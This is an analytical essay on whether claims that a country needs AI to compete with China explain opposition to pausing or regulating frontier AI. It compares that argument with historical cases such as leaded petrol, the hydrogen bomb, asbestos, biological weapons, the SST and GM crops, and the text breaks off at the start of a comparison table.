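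Johnson relied more on the threat from China, but he also objected to Congress acting in a hurry. He said Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" because the job had "got to be done right" (Phifer). He wanted company leaders to meet with Congress and work out a balance, and he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves (Reuters). Someone who saw no threat from China could hold the same views about haste and self-regulation.

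Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said that America must not lose its lead (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with Chinese firms, which train their models on the output of closed American ones (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But his main objection was about responsibility. He said the labs wanted a "liability shield", which the government would not provide. "They can slow down any time they want to," he added (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, three weeks after Amodei had published a three-part plan, Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions".

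Sacks made a plain necessity claim about GDP in 2025, but in 2026 he mostly attacked the critics' motives. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had called AI alarmism the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. He later dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

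Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as safety tests that only the largest companies can afford. The worry is reasonable, and Karpf, who wants more regulation than Sacks does, partly shares it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. But while Sacks's distrust leads him to reject Amodei's rules, Karpf concludes from the same distrust that the industry should not be trusted to police itself and that the government should write its own rules.

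Competition law complicates Johnson and Bessent's answer that the companies can simply slow down. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but agreeing with them to slow down together may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of work each company does by itself, but a joint slowdown is harder to arrange without the government's help.

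Others doubt that anyone could enforce a slowdown. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it "ought not to be too hard", because only about half a dozen companies can advance the frontier of AI. He is probably right that there are few companies to watch, but that doesn't show how the US and Chinese governments would check on each other.

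### From self-policing to guardrails

On 29 September Trump announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves, with internal and external reviews of the technology (AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). In early November he went a little further. Asked on CBS whether America should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, Trump said that the risks were manageable, that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, and that "I don't mind guardrails". He did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). (China does regulate AI, as Abiri's examples show.)

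Trump still made the claim about China, but he now used it to argue about how strict the rules should be instead of whether to have any. The change may not have meant much. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Amodei then set out principles for legislation. Besides the audits and inside evaluators already described, he proposed letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

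The security argument applies most directly to the plan's waiting period. If Chinese models are seven months behind and Chinese developers do not wait, one delay could shorten the lead by two or three months, and three could nearly eliminate it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could continue other research while it waits. Audits need not shorten the lead if companies can do them while they work, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject the whole plan.

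### Cause or justification

The timing does not show whether Trump opposes restricting AI because of China or cites China to justify a choice he had already made, since he introduced the policy and the argument for it together. Basu describes him as an accelerationist "from the start", and in his first week back in office he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight and called for American dominance in AI.

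Politicians who oppose a pause only because China would carry on should welcome a deal that bound China too. But Stan reports that Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, and Johnson rejected a transnational regulator. They may think that China would cheat, which is a fair concern, but then they should want better ways to check compliance, which the employees' letter had asked for.

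Trump's other decisions also fit the China argument rather poorly. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. Defenders say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but a president who mainly feared losing the lead would have had good reason to refuse. According to ABC News, the government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models despite that fear.

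The claim looks more like a justification for Trump's decisions than a cause of them. It may matter more to members of Congress who have no settled view of AI and hear about China from companies, voters and their own leaders. The hearings Leach studied suggest that such claims can at least persuade senators not to take a pause seriously.

Events could help to distinguish these explanations. If officials are responding to China, they should oppose restriction more firmly when Chinese models catch up and less firmly when those models fall behind. If Burry is right, officials will watch investment and share prices, and a slump in AI spending that happened anyway would leave them with less to protect. If elections matter most, officials will soften their opposition when voters turn against AI. Trump's remark about guardrails fits this last explanation best, because it came within a week of midterm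 elections in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. But it was only a remark, and he partly took it back.

Researchers could also run an experiment in which they brief a random half of state legislators on how long the American lead over China is and how little a particular bill would shorten it, then compare how the two halves vote. If the briefing made no difference, even among legislators who had cited China and believed the figures, the argument about China probably had not decided their votes.

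The most direct evidence would be memos and messages written before a decision. They could show whether officials discussed China while deciding or only when writing the announcement. Governments usually keep such papers closed for years, but those on many older technologies are now open.

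## Past technologies where claimed need delayed or reversed restriction

In May 1925 Emery Hayhurst, a public health expert in Ohio, wrote privately to a government official about a doctor who wanted the public to stop using leaded petrol. Hayhurst could "quite agree" with the doctor, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". If supervision could make a dangerous thing safe, he wrote, its use had to go ahead "if we are to survive among the nations". The letter appears in Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), a history of the dispute. It suggests that belief in this need did influence Hayhurst, but he was also a paid consultant to the company that sold the lead.

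The same difficulty arises with the hydrogen bomb, asbestos and nuclear power. In each case, a government rejected, delayed or reversed a restriction after people argued that the country needed the technology, but other pressures also favored that outcome.

### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. Researchers at General Motors discovered this in the early 1920s, and the company and its partners sold the additive through the Ethyl Corporation. At the US Surgeon General's conference on the additive's safety, held in Washington on 20 May 1925, Frank Howard spoke for Ethyl and called the development of motor fuels "essential in our civilization" and the additive an "apparent gift of God". Many people feared at the time that oil would run short, and Howard said the additive was a certain way to save petroleum.

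Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Two years later, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and 35 others became seriously ill. At least 17 workers died across the industry, according to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the public would be poisoned so gradually that nearly every car would run on leaded petrol before the government noticed.

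General Motors' researchers knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also stopped knock, though it took far more alcohol than lead and nobody could patent it. Howard therefore had a better case that the country needed improved fuel than that it needed lead.

Ethyl suspended sales at the end of the conference, and production stopped for more than nine months. A committee of university scientists then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom worked with leaded petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. But the drivers had used it for only about two years, and the committee examined no children. Its members warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. That research never took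 place, and Ethyl's own scientists did the later studies and found no danger.

The United States began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 70 years after it returned to sale. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, largely because petrol contained less of it. Leaded petrol made more efficient engines possible, as Howard had promised, but it also damaged the brains of several generations of children.

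Allowing a technology to be sold while monitoring it for harm is a reasonable compromise, and some people propose it for AI. It failed in this case because the company that profited from the technology was also the one monitoring it.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Several physicists and members of Congress argued that the United States needed to build a hydrogen bomb before the Soviets did. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, expected one such bomb to destroy 100 square miles or more, according to a report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

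The agency's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, the majority thought the bomb's "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage and hoped that American restraint would set an example.

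The committee saw the atomic bomb as a substitute for the Super. Its members argued that building the Super would not stop the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, a large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Committee members Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite every country to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries would probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

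The agency's five commissioners could not agree, and the decision went to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States then had no choice.

At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Milestone Documents reports that by then Oppenheimer had changed his mind, largely because he thought the Soviets were bound to make one eventually.

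There is a strong argument that Truman was right. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, so American restraint would have come too late to prevent a race. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. Truman also could not know how far the Soviet program had got, and if he had waited, Stalin might have been the only leader with hydrogen bombs.

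York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb came three years after the American one, which gives his view some support. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb about 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With bombs like that, it could probably have waited a few years for a hydrogen bomb without becoming defenceless.

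When Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, his advisers said yes. That did not establish that the United States needed one too, since atomic bombs might have been enough to deter the Soviets from using theirs. The United States also never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Sakharov thought Stalin would have refused it or cheated, but the Americans could have asked and continued their research while they waited for an answer.

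Violations of the pledge would have been easier to detect than a secret training run during a joint pause on AI. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust, and a hydrogen bomb test would have been even harder to hide.

### Asbestos

Asbestos resists heat and corrosion, but breathing in its fibres causes cancer and scars the lungs. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in stages over several years. The agency expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

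Manufacturers objected that some asbestos products had no adequate replacement, and brakes were their best example. Nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and a study commissioned by the EPA itself cast doubt on whether safe replacements for these would be available soon.

A federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Judge Smith found that the EPA had not worked out how many lives labels or stricter workplace rules would save. Parts of the ban were also extremely expensive. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each.

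Banning brakes and similar products was much more cost-effective, and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. Smith wrote that the court would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the agency's figures. He rejected it because the EPA had not studied whether worse substitute brakes would cause more road deaths. That was a fair question, but once manufacturers produced credible evidence that a substitute might be dangerous, the law required the EPA to compare the two dangers before the ban could stand.

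Asbestos remained illegal in flooring felt, a few paper products and any new uses. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law ineffective because the EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals after the ruling. By the time Congress strengthened the law in 2016, the United States had almost stopped using asbestos, partly because of lawsuits from sick workers.

The last American users of raw asbestos were eight chlorine plants owned by three companies. The plants used asbestos sheets, called diaphragms, to separate the chlorine and caustic soda they made from salt water. In 2022 the EPA proposed giving them two years to stop using asbestos. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and companies and local officials warned that losing so much of it so quickly could disrupt supplies.

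This claim relied on the false assumption that needing chlorine meant needing asbestos. Two-thirds of American chlorine was already made without asbestos, according to EHS Today's *EPA Bans Last Form of Asbestos*, and the EPA noted that there are other ways to disinfect water. Chlorine makers had been able to use membranes instead of asbestos diaphragms since the 1970s, and asbestos-free diaphragms were in development by the mid-1980s. But the companies had a good argument for more time, because they could not convert every plant at once.

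The final rule, EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), banned imports of asbestos for these plants as soon as it took effect and gave the plants five years to stop using it. A company converting three plants to membranes had eight years to convert the second and twelve to convert the third. OxyChem, which planned to convert three, had given the agency detailed schedules. Olin asked for seven years to convert its two plants, but the EPA allowed it five because Olin did not explain why it had to wait two years before starting.

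The ban could also be opposed on cost. The EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at no more than $6,000 a year, while by its less favourable estimate the rule would cost the chlorine industry $34 million to $43 million a year. The benefit figure leaves out other lung diseases and the cleaner air from more efficient plants, which might be worth millions. Even so, someone could have doubted that this ban was worthwhile because of its cost, without mentioning drinking water.

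Chlorine makers nearly won more time under the EPA's asbestos rule. In June 2025 the EPA, by then under President Trump, asked the court to pause the lawsuits over the rule while the agency reconsidered parts of it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025). The agency dropped that plan three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

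On 19 November 2026, the court that had struck down the 1989 asbestos ban dismissed every challenge to the new one. Industry groups wanted a weaker rule, while a union and several health groups wanted a stronger one. Judge Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of them had shown standing, an injury that entitles them to sue. The rule remains in force and the plants must keep to their deadlines (Gelman, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, 2026). But the court did not decide whether the rule was lawful. In September it had thrown out a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, 2026). The asbestos rule might have failed too if the challengers had had standing.

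### Nuclear power after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it cut gas deliveries to Europe, and the price of electricity rose to several times its usual level. Germany and Belgium were about to close their last nuclear reactors under laws passed years earlier. Japan had shut all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had restarted only some of them. People still worried about accidents and radioactive waste, but all three countries now had a more urgent reason to run their reactors.

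Germany's last three reactors produced about 6% of its electricity and were due to close at the end of 2022. The government replaced Russian gas with liquefied gas from overseas, burned more coal, and asked people to use less energy. It opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December, after about 200 days of construction. In the governing coalition, the Greens wanted to keep two reactors in reserve for the winter, while the Free Democrats wanted to run all three for longer. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered all three reactors to stay open until 15 April 2023, and they closed that day, three and a half months later than planned because of the energy crisis.

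The claimed need for nuclear power had a greater effect in Belgium. A 2003 law required all seven reactors to close by 2025. In March 2022 the government, which included Green parties, decided to keep the two newest running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. The other five reactors still closed, the last in November 2025. Three had shut before the repeal, and by then the other two could not easily be kept open.

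In August 2022 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, called for restarting more nuclear reactors and working on new ones. A law passed in 2023 allows some reactors to run for more than 60 years, and in 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. However, Japan kept the stricter safety rules it had adopted after Fukushima. In 2024 its regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

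Many people think the original phase-outs were a mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closures after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because of air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown made people heat their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. That is more than most estimates of deaths from radiation released at Fukushima. Both results depend on models of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, but they are serious evidence that precautionary regulation can cause deaths.

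Supporters of the phase-outs reply that a rare disaster can be worth guarding against even if a decade passes without one. They can also question how much nuclear power helped in the crisis. Much of Europe's gas heats homes and supplies factories, and reactors could not easily replace it for those uses. At times in 2022, around half of France's reactors were out of service, many because of corrosion or checks for it, and France had to import electricity.

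The deaths from coal are probably the strongest evidence from these cases for opponents of an AI pause, because they show how restricting one technology can leave people exposed to a worse one. But governments that changed course on nuclear power had decades of experience with hundreds of reactors. Future AI models have no such record, so a mistaken restriction on AI would be harder to identify than Germany's mistake, if it was one.

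### What need did and what other causes did

One way to judge how much a claim of need mattered is to ask what would probably have happened without it. Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb is the clearest case. If his advisers had said that the Soviets could not build one, he would have had much less reason to overrule the scientists. No company had a large hydrogen bomb business to protect, and no law required him to go ahead. But he was also under political pressure. The Communists had just won the civil war in China, and a president who turned down a powerful new weapon would have faced fierce attacks in Congress.

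Claimed need probably mattered less for leaded petrol. General Motors paid for the government's first study of the additive. By August 1924 Ethyl had asked to approve the results before publication, and the government agreed. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik lists historians who explain the episode by General Motors' competition with Ford or by industry's power over science. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 did so because harm had not been proven, and it could have reached the same conclusion even if nobody had appealed to the needs of civilization.

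However, talk of need may have affected how much proof people demanded. Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health experts, faced with warnings about limited oil, wanted overwhelming evidence of harm before they would support a ban. Henderson instead wanted the companies to prove that the fuel was safe. There was so little evidence either way that whichever side had to provide the proof was likely to lose.

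The 1991 asbestos ruling depended mainly on the law. Judge Smith objected that the EPA had not examined milder rules even for products with good substitutes, so the ban would have been legally vulnerable without any claim of need. Under the 2016 version of the law, the agency no longer has to show that a ban is the least burdensome choice. In 2024, by contrast, the plants clearly got more time because chlorine was needed. Industry power alone does not explain that result very well, because if it did, Olin would probably have got the seven years it wanted too.

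Industry power explains even less about nuclear power in 2022. German operators had prepared to close their reactors and were not eager to keep them running. Engie, which runs Belgium's reactors, agreed to the extension only after long negotiations in which the government capped the company's nuclear waste costs. Over a few months, the reactors' dangers had hardly changed but the need for electricity had, so the crisis most likely caused the change in policy. Cost and practical limits then determined how far the policy changed. For example, Germany's reactors were running low on fuel, and new fuel would have taken many months to arrive.

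Need seems to have changed policy most in two cases, after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and after Russia cut off gas, and in both it became urgent suddenly. The need created by an ageing population grows slowly, and governments can see it coming decades ahead. A Chinese model that was clearly better than any American one would be much closer to the shock of 1949, and might quickly lead politicians who now accept some guardrails to oppose them.

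## Past technologies restricted despite claims of need

In a statement on 25 November 1969, preserved in the Meselson Archive, President Richard Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and limited American research on them to defence. Sixteen months later, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner. European governments kept farmers from growing most genetically modified crops, and England stopped companies from fracking for shale gas.

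In all four cases, people argued that the country needed the technology. Each case has a close counterpart that went ahead, and comparing the two helps show why the argument failed.

### Biological weapons

The claim of need came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces. A week before the announcement, their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told Nixon and his advisers that biological weapons cost little and were mainly useful as a deterrent. Without them, he said, the United States could answer a germ attack only with a massive conventional or nuclear strike, and the government's production plant in Arkansas, once closed, would take two to three years to reopen. According to minutes published by Air University, Wheeler said the Chiefs believed "it would be a catastrophe if we can't respond".

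Every other agency wanted to keep only defensive research because, according to the National Security Council staff's summary of the policy review, germs are unreliable and hard to confine to a target. A reply in kind would also come late, because the United States would first have to detect the attack and then wait for its own germs to make people ill. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and the reply another two weeks to take effect. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make germs unnecessary. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

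The United States also had little to give up. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the review's main report, listed only eight aircraft sprayers and no missiles ready to carry germs. The whole programme cost about $36 million a year.

At the same meeting, Nixon's advisers reached the opposite conclusion about chemical weapons. Nerve gas works within minutes, and an army that retaliates with it forces the attacker to fight in clumsy protective suits too. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to renounce germ weapons but thought chemical ones were necessary for deterrence. Nixon kept a chemical arsenal and promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals.

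This is unusually good evidence that perceived need made the difference. The same people made both decisions in the same month. Much of the public anger was about chemicals, including tear gas in Vietnam and accidents with stored agents, so if Nixon had simply been giving in to protest, he would have had at least as much reason to give up chemical weapons.

Politics still influenced the decision. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes a government that urgently wanted to answer its critics and a president who wanted credit as a peacemaker. He could easily get that credit by giving up a weapon that most of his advisers thought useless. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it may also have had a selfish reason to discourage poorer countries from adopting germ weapons as a cheap alternative. The review noted that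 even countries with little industry could make crude ones.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing these weapons but did not provide for on-site inspections. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, when the treaty was nearly ready, according to testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover. An anthrax outbreak in the Urals killed scores of people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed natural causes. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military researchers had caused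 it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992).

American conduct may have made this worse. Wampler reports that the CIA secretly kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says that in the late 1960s the United States deliberately spread false hints of a secret programme, which may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

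People who distrust a joint pause on AI can fairly cite this history. A rival signed a treaty and then broke it for nearly two decades. Outsiders learned the full scale of the violations only when senior scientists defected. A pause that relied on promises could fail in the same way.

But the cheating does not show that Nixon was wrong to act alone. He gave up the weapons because he assumed that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack, and this did not depend on Soviet honesty. Keeping a few hundred pounds of germs would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. A country can safely give up a technology alone if it would be of little use even against a rival that kept it. Few officials in Washington believe this about frontier AI, but it might be true of some military uses, such as letting a model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

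### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s, Boeing began developing a supersonic transport, mostly with federal money. Supporters said it would create up to 50,000 jobs and that American airlines would otherwise spend heavily on foreign aircraft, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Britain and France were already building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144. President Nixon linked the aircraft to America's technological leadership in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, but promised that production would not begin until the government had settled all environmental concerns.

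Opponents objected to the rising cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. On 18 March 1971, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding. The administration, the unions and the industry pressed the Senate to save it (The Harvard Crimson, *Senate Defeats SST*). Nixon telephoned a wavering Republican senator to plead for his vote (Time, *How the SST Died*). On 24 March, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes. The administration tried to revive the project in May but lost by 58 to 37 (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

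In a statement collected by The American Presidency Project, Nixon called the March vote a severe blow to tens of thousands of workers and to American leadership in aerospace. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that the United States would lose its world lead in building aircraft within ten years. The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs during an aerospace slump, according to HistoryLink.

American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* points out that Goldwater was wrong about the lead. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde in 1973. The foreign projects needed huge subsidies and produced only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s (Invention & Technology, *The Other Ssts*). Airbus did eventually catch up with Boeing, but by selling ordinary jets. The people who warned about competition were right that America's rivals were ahead, but wrong to assume without separate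 evidence that the race was worth winning.

Britain and France continued with Concorde even though some British ministers wanted to stop. Their 1962 agreement had no withdrawal clause, and when a new British government considered cancelling in 1964, it found that France might sue. American Heritage suggests that Congress, too, might have kept funding the American supersonic transport (SST) if the project had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake. This supports Peter Barnett's argument that AI will become harder to restrain as companies and investors commit more to it.

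Ending the SST was also easier than restricting AI would be because the project needed new public money, so its supporters had to win votes to continue it. Private companies fund most frontier AI and can keep developing it if Congress does nothing, and a typical AI bill would need more than the 51 Senate votes that stopped the SST.

In 1973 the United States went further and banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. In June 2025 Trump told regulators to repeal that ban in an order called *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The order again appealed to leadership, an argument that had failed in 1971, but it also relied on newer designs that may be much quieter.

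### Genetic engineering in food and medicine

Since the 1980s, people with diabetes have injected insulin made by genetically modified (GM) bacteria, and few Europeans have objected. Opposition was much stronger when American GM soya and maize arrived in the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004 because several governments refused to support approvals. A 2015 change in the law let member states ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

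The Eurobarometer, a survey run for the European Commission, measured how attitudes to medical and food uses of biotechnology differed. Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public* that in November 1999 opposition to GM food was widespread, while attitudes to medical and environmental uses remained positive. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, compared seven uses of biotechnology. People rated genetic tests and medicines most favourably and food least favourably. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, he found that the less useful people thought an application was, the riskier and less acceptable they thought it.

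As with the German ratings of AI, these averages might not describe how any one person thinks. Gaskell and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, therefore looked at how individuals combined the two judgements. Some people saw both risks and benefits and seemed to weigh one against the other. Others used a lexicographic heuristic, judging by the most important feature alone. If they saw no benefit in GM food, they rejected it, largely regardless of how risky they thought it was.

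This is quite a sensible way to shop. If two tins of tomatoes taste the same and cost the same, a shopper has no reason to accept even a tiny risk from one of them. Telling the shopper that the risk is even smaller will not help, because they would still get nothing in return for taking it.

A lack of benefits does not fully explain the opposition to GM food, because promising benefits mostly failed to win people over. A later Eurobarometer asked people whether they would buy GM food if it had particular advantages. For every advantage, more people said no than yes, and a lower price was the least persuasive, according to Scoop's *European Consumers Not Tempted to GM Food*. (The report comes from a group that wanted New Zealand to stay free of GM crops, but it quotes the survey directly.) However, people's answers about hypothetical products do not always predict what they buy. British supermarkets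 sold a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato paste from 1996, and it sold well until the controversy led them to withdraw it. Rowe and Watermeyer, who reviewed research on attitudes for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found a consistent link between perceived benefit and acceptance. People may have to see a benefit for themselves before it changes their minds, and this may also be true of AI in nursing homes.

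Companies that sold GM seeds claimed that the world needed GM food. In 1998 one of them, Monsanto, ran advertisements in Europe arguing that biotechnology, rather than worry, would feed the starving. Monsanto was appealing to other people's need, since European shops were full and the first GM crops mostly made weeds and insects easier for farmers to control. That year, delegates from many African countries objected to companies using images of their hungry people to sell the technology.

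The case for GM crops was stronger than their advertisements made it seem. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by about 22% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. European caution may also have done harm abroad. In 2002, Zambia rejected American GM maize during a food shortage, citing health worries, but it also feared losing exports to Europe. The Zambians who went without this maize could not vote in Europe, which may be one reason their need carried so little weight there. People in poor countries who could benefit from AI would be in a similar position if rich countries paused it.

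European farmers import around 30 million tonnes of soya a year to feed their animals, and most of it is GM. Europe cannot easily grow enough protein to replace it. Governments that do not let their own farmers grow GM crops have made no serious attempt to stop these imports. Shoppers rarely notice them because meat from animals fed on GM soya needs no label.

The EU is now loosening its rules for some food crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law about new genomic techniques, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. Plants will be exempt from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Supporters stressed crops that survive drought and disease, and competition from countries with lighter rules. The negotiators kept the stricter rules for plants designed to tolerate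 weedkiller, the best-known trait of the first GM crops. This exception fits Gaskell's findings, though lawmakers also had environmental reasons for it.

### Shale gas in England

Fracking means pumping liquid into rock at high pressure to release gas, and it can set off small earthquakes. In August 2019, a tremor of magnitude 2.9 shook houses near a well in Lancashire run by the company Cuadrilla. That November, weeks before a general election, the British government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England until there was convincing new evidence that the practice was safe.

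On 22 September 2022, with Europe short of Russian gas, the new British prime minister, Liz Truss, lifted the moratorium on fracking, citing energy security. The same day, the government published a British Geological Survey review, which found that forecasting tremors from fracking was still very difficult. Ministers were now willing to accept more disturbance because they thought the country needed the gas.

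Many people doubted that fracking would help. Kwasi Kwarteng, later Truss's chancellor, was business secretary that March when he wrote that producing enough gas could take up to a decade and would not lower the European price any time soon. Pipelines connect the British gas market to the rest of Europe, so British producers would sell at roughly the European price. Even Cuadrilla's founder, Chris Cornelius, said that fracking would not work in Britain on a meaningful scale. In terms of the four premises, the crisis was real, but any relief from fracking looked likely to be small and slow to arrive.

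Local people had opposed the drilling for years. Lancashire's county council turned down Cuadrilla's plans in 2015, and ministers overruled it the following year. In Britain the state owns the gas under people's land, so villagers faced the lorries and tremors without any automatic share of the profits, whereas American landowners often own the gas and earn royalties from it. Truss promised to allow fracking only where local people supported it, but few if any places were known to support it.

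Conservative members of Parliament from areas with shale gas were among the critics. On 19 October the government defeated a Labour attempt to force a ban, but dozens of Conservatives did not vote, and confusion over whether they had to humiliated Truss. She resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium the following week, five weeks after Truss lifted it.

The energy argument may have lost partly because Truss was politically weak. She lost office mainly because her tax cuts had alarmed financial markets, and a stronger prime minister might have kept the new policy. Sunak had said that summer that he would allow fracking where local people supported it. But he restored the moratorium while gas was expensive and winter was coming, which suggests he did not think the country would lose much without fracking.

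Belgium and Germany faced the same shortage that autumn, but the nuclear reactors they kept open were already producing electricity.

### The four points compared

The table compares these four cases with the earlier ones, in which governments rejected, delayed or reversed a restriction. The entries describe each situation as decision-makers saw it at the time.

| Case | Perceived need | Substitute | Who bore the risk | Did a rival have to agree? |
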